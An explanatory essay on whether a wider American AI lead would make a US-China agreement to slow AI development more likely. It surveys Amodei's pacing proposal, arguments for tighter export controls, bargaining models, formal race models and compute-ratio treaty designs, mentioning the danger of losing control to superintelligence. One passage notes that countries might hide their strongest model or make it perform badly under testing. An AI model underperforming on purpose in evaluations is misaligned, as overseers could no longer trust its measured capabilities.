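There is also pressure for limits inside the United States. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans could lose control to superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. An appeal from one representative is much weaker than the vote that pushed President Harding into naval talks in 1921, but it is a reason for restraint that does not depend on China catching up.

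## Would a wider AI lead make an agreement more likely?

Americans who want AI companies to slow down disagree about whether the United States should widen its lead over China. Some say it should, because they think China won't accept limits while it can hope to catch up. Others think a wider lead would frighten China and give the United States less reason to negotiate.

### The case for a wider lead

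Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants both to slow down and to stay ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

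According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He wanted them to withhold advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs without permission. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he admitted the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. In his argument, then, a lead mainly gives the leader time to use for safety.

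Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control and AI policy for the US government, wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* before the Beijing summit in May 2026. He estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI, and he believes China sees safety talks as a way to get technology. When the two governments held an AI dialogue in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

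McGuire thinks an effective agreement is impossible as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He estimates that much tighter export controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then probably want to negotiate even modest limits on American AI, and would comply with an agreement because it feared superior American models would expose any violation. He rejects two alternatives: letting China catch up and hoping it behaves well, or waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change its priorities.

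In the earlier bargaining example, no deal was possible when A expected to win 80 and B expected to win 50, but many were possible once both expected A to win 80. By this argument, a wider lead would help only if it changed B's forecast in the same way, so it would achieve nothing if B still believed it could catch up.

China has refused nuclear limits while it has the smaller arsenal, which is a reason to doubt that such a forecast would lead it to sign. McGuire himself reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Leaders who think this way could respond to a widening AI gap by working harder on their own chips.

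### The case against it

Chinese officials say that efforts to preserve the American lead obstruct cooperation. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who responded to Amodei by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An editorial in Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. These statements are also bargaining positions, since China wants the chip controls lifted regardless of its views on AI safety.

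American critics, who do not share China's interest in the controls, have made a similar argument. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised an earlier essay by Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which measures that one country considers defensive look aggressive to another. Bauschard (2026) raises the same worry in *The Race to What?*, asking how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

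China could react to a wider American lead by stealing technology. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry dismissed the accusation as groundless. If it is true, being a few months behind is already enough to motivate theft. It would still be unclear whether China would steal more if it were two years behind, or resort to sabotage or war.

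China could also retaliate economically. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. In the example, if retaliation raised A's cost of racing from 10 to 30, A's minimum demand would fall from 70 to 50. The side that is behind therefore has some leverage, which it might use if the other side tried to widen the gap.

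In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) accept part of each side's case. They argue that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual one. They would thus use pressure to reach terms China could accept, whereas Amodei treats the lead as something to preserve.

A wider lead might also make the United States less interested in an agreement. Kumari reports that in September Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". People who favour restraint may also see less need for a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese companies learn from American models, published research and proven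 methods, so an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its companies without losing its lead, and might not need an agreement with China.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take much longer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slower progress, far more time than the American lead could provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

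Much of the dispute therefore depends on how long safety work will take. A 24-month lead could be enough for the United States to do the work alone if it takes 18 months, but would not remove the need for a deal if it takes ten years. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### When a race could destroy the prize

A shared danger can make an agreement attractive to a leader that expects to win. In the earlier example based on *AI 2027*, a 50% chance that both sides would lose everything was enough to make an equal split acceptable. Smaller risks can have the same effect. Suppose A expects to win 80 of 100, each side loses 10 by racing, and the race may also destroy everything for both. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an agreement would remove this danger completely. The least A will accept is then 80 multiplied by the chance of avoiding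 the disaster, minus 10.

| Danger that both expect from racing | A's minimum | B's minimum | Shares for A that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |
| 20% | 54 | 6 | 54 to 94 |
| 30% | 46 | 4 | 46 to 96 |

If both sides put the danger of disaster at 30%, A would accept an equal split, even though it still expects to win any race that does not end in disaster. B would also accept less, because the danger reduces the value of its small chance of success. But these results depend on what each side believes. If B puts the danger at 30% and A thinks there is none, A's minimum stays at 70.

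The risk of disaster can make a deal possible even when both sides are too confident. If A expects 80, B expects 50 and both see a 20% risk of disaster, A would accept no less than 54 and B no less than 30, so any share for A between 54 and 70 would satisfy both. A risk of about 8% would be just enough to make a deal possible. B could agree without first accepting that it was going to lose, which is the change of mind that McGuire hopes tighter controls will bring about.

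A wider lead raises the level of danger at which the leader would accept an equal split.

| Share A expects if the race avoids disaster | Danger at which A would accept 50 |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | 25% |
| 90 | 33% |

The effect is stronger if the leader uses its extra time well. If a wide lead let A work more carefully and reduced the danger from 30% to 10%, A's minimum demand would rise from 46 to 62. The lead would then make the world safer but an equal agreement less likely. Amodei could reasonably welcome that result, since he wants safe development more than a treaty. B would welcome it less, because it would be safer from disaster but face a stronger rival.

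### What formal models say about the gap

Economists and other researchers have modelled races in which haste can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams that each decide once how much safety to sacrifice for a better chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that in their model a disaster leaves every team with nothing, and "enmity" measures how much a team dislikes losing to another. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level depends on the gap between the first and second teams.

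A simplified version with two teams shows how. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the safety level is also the chance that its technology works without disaster. The leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it loses instead, it keeps a fraction of a safe outcome, 1 − e, where e is enmity. It won't try to overtake as long as

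s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving enmity to 0.5 would double the safety level. This supports Amodei's claim that a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, but it also supports his critics, because a pressure campaign that doubled both the lead and enmity would leave the danger unchanged.

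The teams in this model act only once and cannot negotiate, so it is more useful for understanding caution than treaties. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies a race over time in which rivals can learn more by waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances steadily at less than their maximum speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as that gap widens.

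Fudenberg and Koh examine a strategy they call pacing. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety, then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. If the firms are level, they pause together unless they have already gone too far beyond safety. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels of risk they may race or pace, and at high levels racing is no longer a stable outcome.

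Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with safety. Pacing together is then at least as profitable as racing together if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here h is the constant yearly risk that would make racing as unattractive as the actual risk does, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is 0.6, the condition requires h to be about 8%. Faster safety research lowers the required risk, because a firm that waits for safety loses less.

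In the pacing strategy, a firm that is ahead waits while the follower keeps racing, and both hold back only when they are level. That is closer to the parity claim than to McGuire's argument. However, Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms without a treaty, and suggest only tentatively that the results might apply to the United States and China. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because a cheater can build a larger lead before being discovered.

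*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes another recent model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model includes the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. In some conditions, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to exploit the opening. This ends when the laggard starts to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, persuading Chinese leaders of the danger would do more to encourage restraint than cutting off their compute.

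Experimental evidence suggests that fear of the risks alone may not be enough to prevent unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race game did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum private risk was 0.9 instead of 0.6. Their position in the race did affect their choices, and according to the title, falling behind drove the unsafe ones. A government would have more information and more to lose than a player in an experiment. Neither of the experiment's two main predictions, both registered in advance, held up, so the finding about position needs confirmation.

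### How AI differs from ships and missiles

The history of arms limits can be a poor guide to AI if AI lacks the features that made those limits possible. A country needs only enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so it can accept a smaller arsenal and still be safe. There may be no comparable point at which a country has enough AI. Parrack (2026) explains in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute lets a country run more experiments and use more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. But the returns diminish. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and that this could make its research only 1.9 times faster. A country may also be able to have enough AI for a particular purpose, such as defending a power grid against cyberattacks, even if it can never have enough overall.

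Inspectors can count chips much as they counted battleships and missile launchers, but not algorithms. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, argues that treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap is a mistake, because AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories and talent. It also thinks China would gain from slowing everyone else while trying to speed itself up. Its criticism is strongest against a limit on AI's abilities, since a limit on chips would at least apply to physical objects, as the 1963 test ban applied to explosions that each side could detect from a distance.

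A lead in AI can also change much faster than a lead in ships or missiles. If China is only six to eight months behind, the balance could shift several times during talks as long as those on START. Parrack adds that the lead is illusory if China can steal model weights or research secrets, because theft could erase much of it overnight. The gap in chips probably changes more slowly than the gap in models and would be a more stable basis for an agreement.

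Private companies hold most of the capability that a government would be promising to limit. An AI treaty would have to bind several competing companies, whereas the United States could scrap its unfinished battleships without the consent of rival shipbuilders. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support.

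In 2026, the leaders of American AI companies were more willing than their president to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call, while Trump described the pressure on his administration as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Company leaders have less power over a president than Congress had in 1921. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms from competition. A promise by the companies would mean little to China unless a government was willing to enforce it.

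### What a compute ratio would do

According to The New Indian Express, an essay by Amodei proposes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on AI's improvement of itself, which he compares to the Cold War SALT agreements. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure the speed of self-improvement from outside a data centre. Amodei accepts that companies might find ways around limits on inputs.

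One way to apply such a speed limit would be to limit the compute each country uses for AI research. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute, and suggests that it could set its own research compute at about twice China's and still extend its lead. He presents this as a choice the United States could make alone. A treaty with the same terms would bind both countries to a 2:1 ratio, which is slightly more favourable to the leader than the 5:3 ratio between the United States and Japan in 1922.

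In the table, China has 100 units of compute and the United States has 900. Each country counts as a single project and splits its compute evenly between research and other uses unless the treaty prevents it.

| Terms | US research | Chinese research | US other uses | Chinese other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Research limited to 2:1 | 100 | 50 | 800 | 50 |
| All compute limited to 2:1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

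A limit on research alone would cut American research compute by more than three-quarters. If Parrack's estimate of diminishing returns held at this scale, American research would run at a little under half its former speed but still about 1.4 times as fast as China's, down from about three times. The United States would gain time for safety work and keep 16 times as much compute as China for other uses. China would fall behind more slowly. In return, it would promise to keep its research compute at or below half of America's, even if it later made enough chips to exceed that.

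As in the bargain Hughes offered Britain, one side gives up a present advantage and the other gives up a future one. But this bargain would not slow China's current research. To reduce the danger from both countries' AI, the two countries would also need a ceiling, such as 50 units for the United States and 25 for China. China might reject a permanent ratio for the reason Goldstein and Salib give, and Japan's experience suggests that such a ratio can become a grievance even after a government has accepted it.

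Verification would be hardest for the terms that suit the United States best. A data centre training a new model can look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the work itself to check how each side divided its compute between the two. Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide that access inside American companies, but China would have to trust them, and Chinese companies would have to admit evaluators whom the United States trusted. Any of these inspectors could learn valuable research methods, which would create the same conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections.

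A limit on all compute would be easier to check because inspectors would only have to count chips and confirm that the surplus was switched off. It would also protect China better against breakout. Under a limit on research alone, the United States could raise its research compute from 100 units to 900 by redirecting chips it already had, while China could only go from 50 to 100. Under a limit on all compute, each could only double its research compute. This version would reassure China most, but an American president would find it hardest to accept, because the United States would have to switch off 700 of its 900 units, including most of the compute that its businesses use every day.

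Better algorithms would weaken either version. If the research each chip could do doubled every year, a ceiling of 100 units would allow as much research after two years as 400 units would today. To stop research from speeding up, the two governments would have to halve the ceiling every year. The ratio between the two countries' research would stay the same if their algorithms improved equally. But if only China's became twice as efficient, its 50 units would do as much research as America's 100.

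China would have a strong reason to pursue such improvements because the treaty would leave it with fewer chips for research. It is already pursuing them. NDTV reports that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the capability gap with models that often cost a fraction as much as American ones. American discoveries would also reach Chinese companies through publications, departing employees and theft, so a secret improvement might not keep the United States ahead for long.

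Negotiators could regularly adjust the ratio to reflect how well each side's models performed. The two governments would then need to test each other's best systems, including unreleased ones. A country that expected a good result to reduce its allowance would have a reason to hide its strongest model or make it perform badly.

A limit on timing would depend less on counting chips. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay each by only two to four weeks. The United States would lose less of its lead under such a rule than under a long pause, so the rule could begin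 without China. To bind both countries, though, inspectors would still need to know when each company had finished a model and what the company was using it for.
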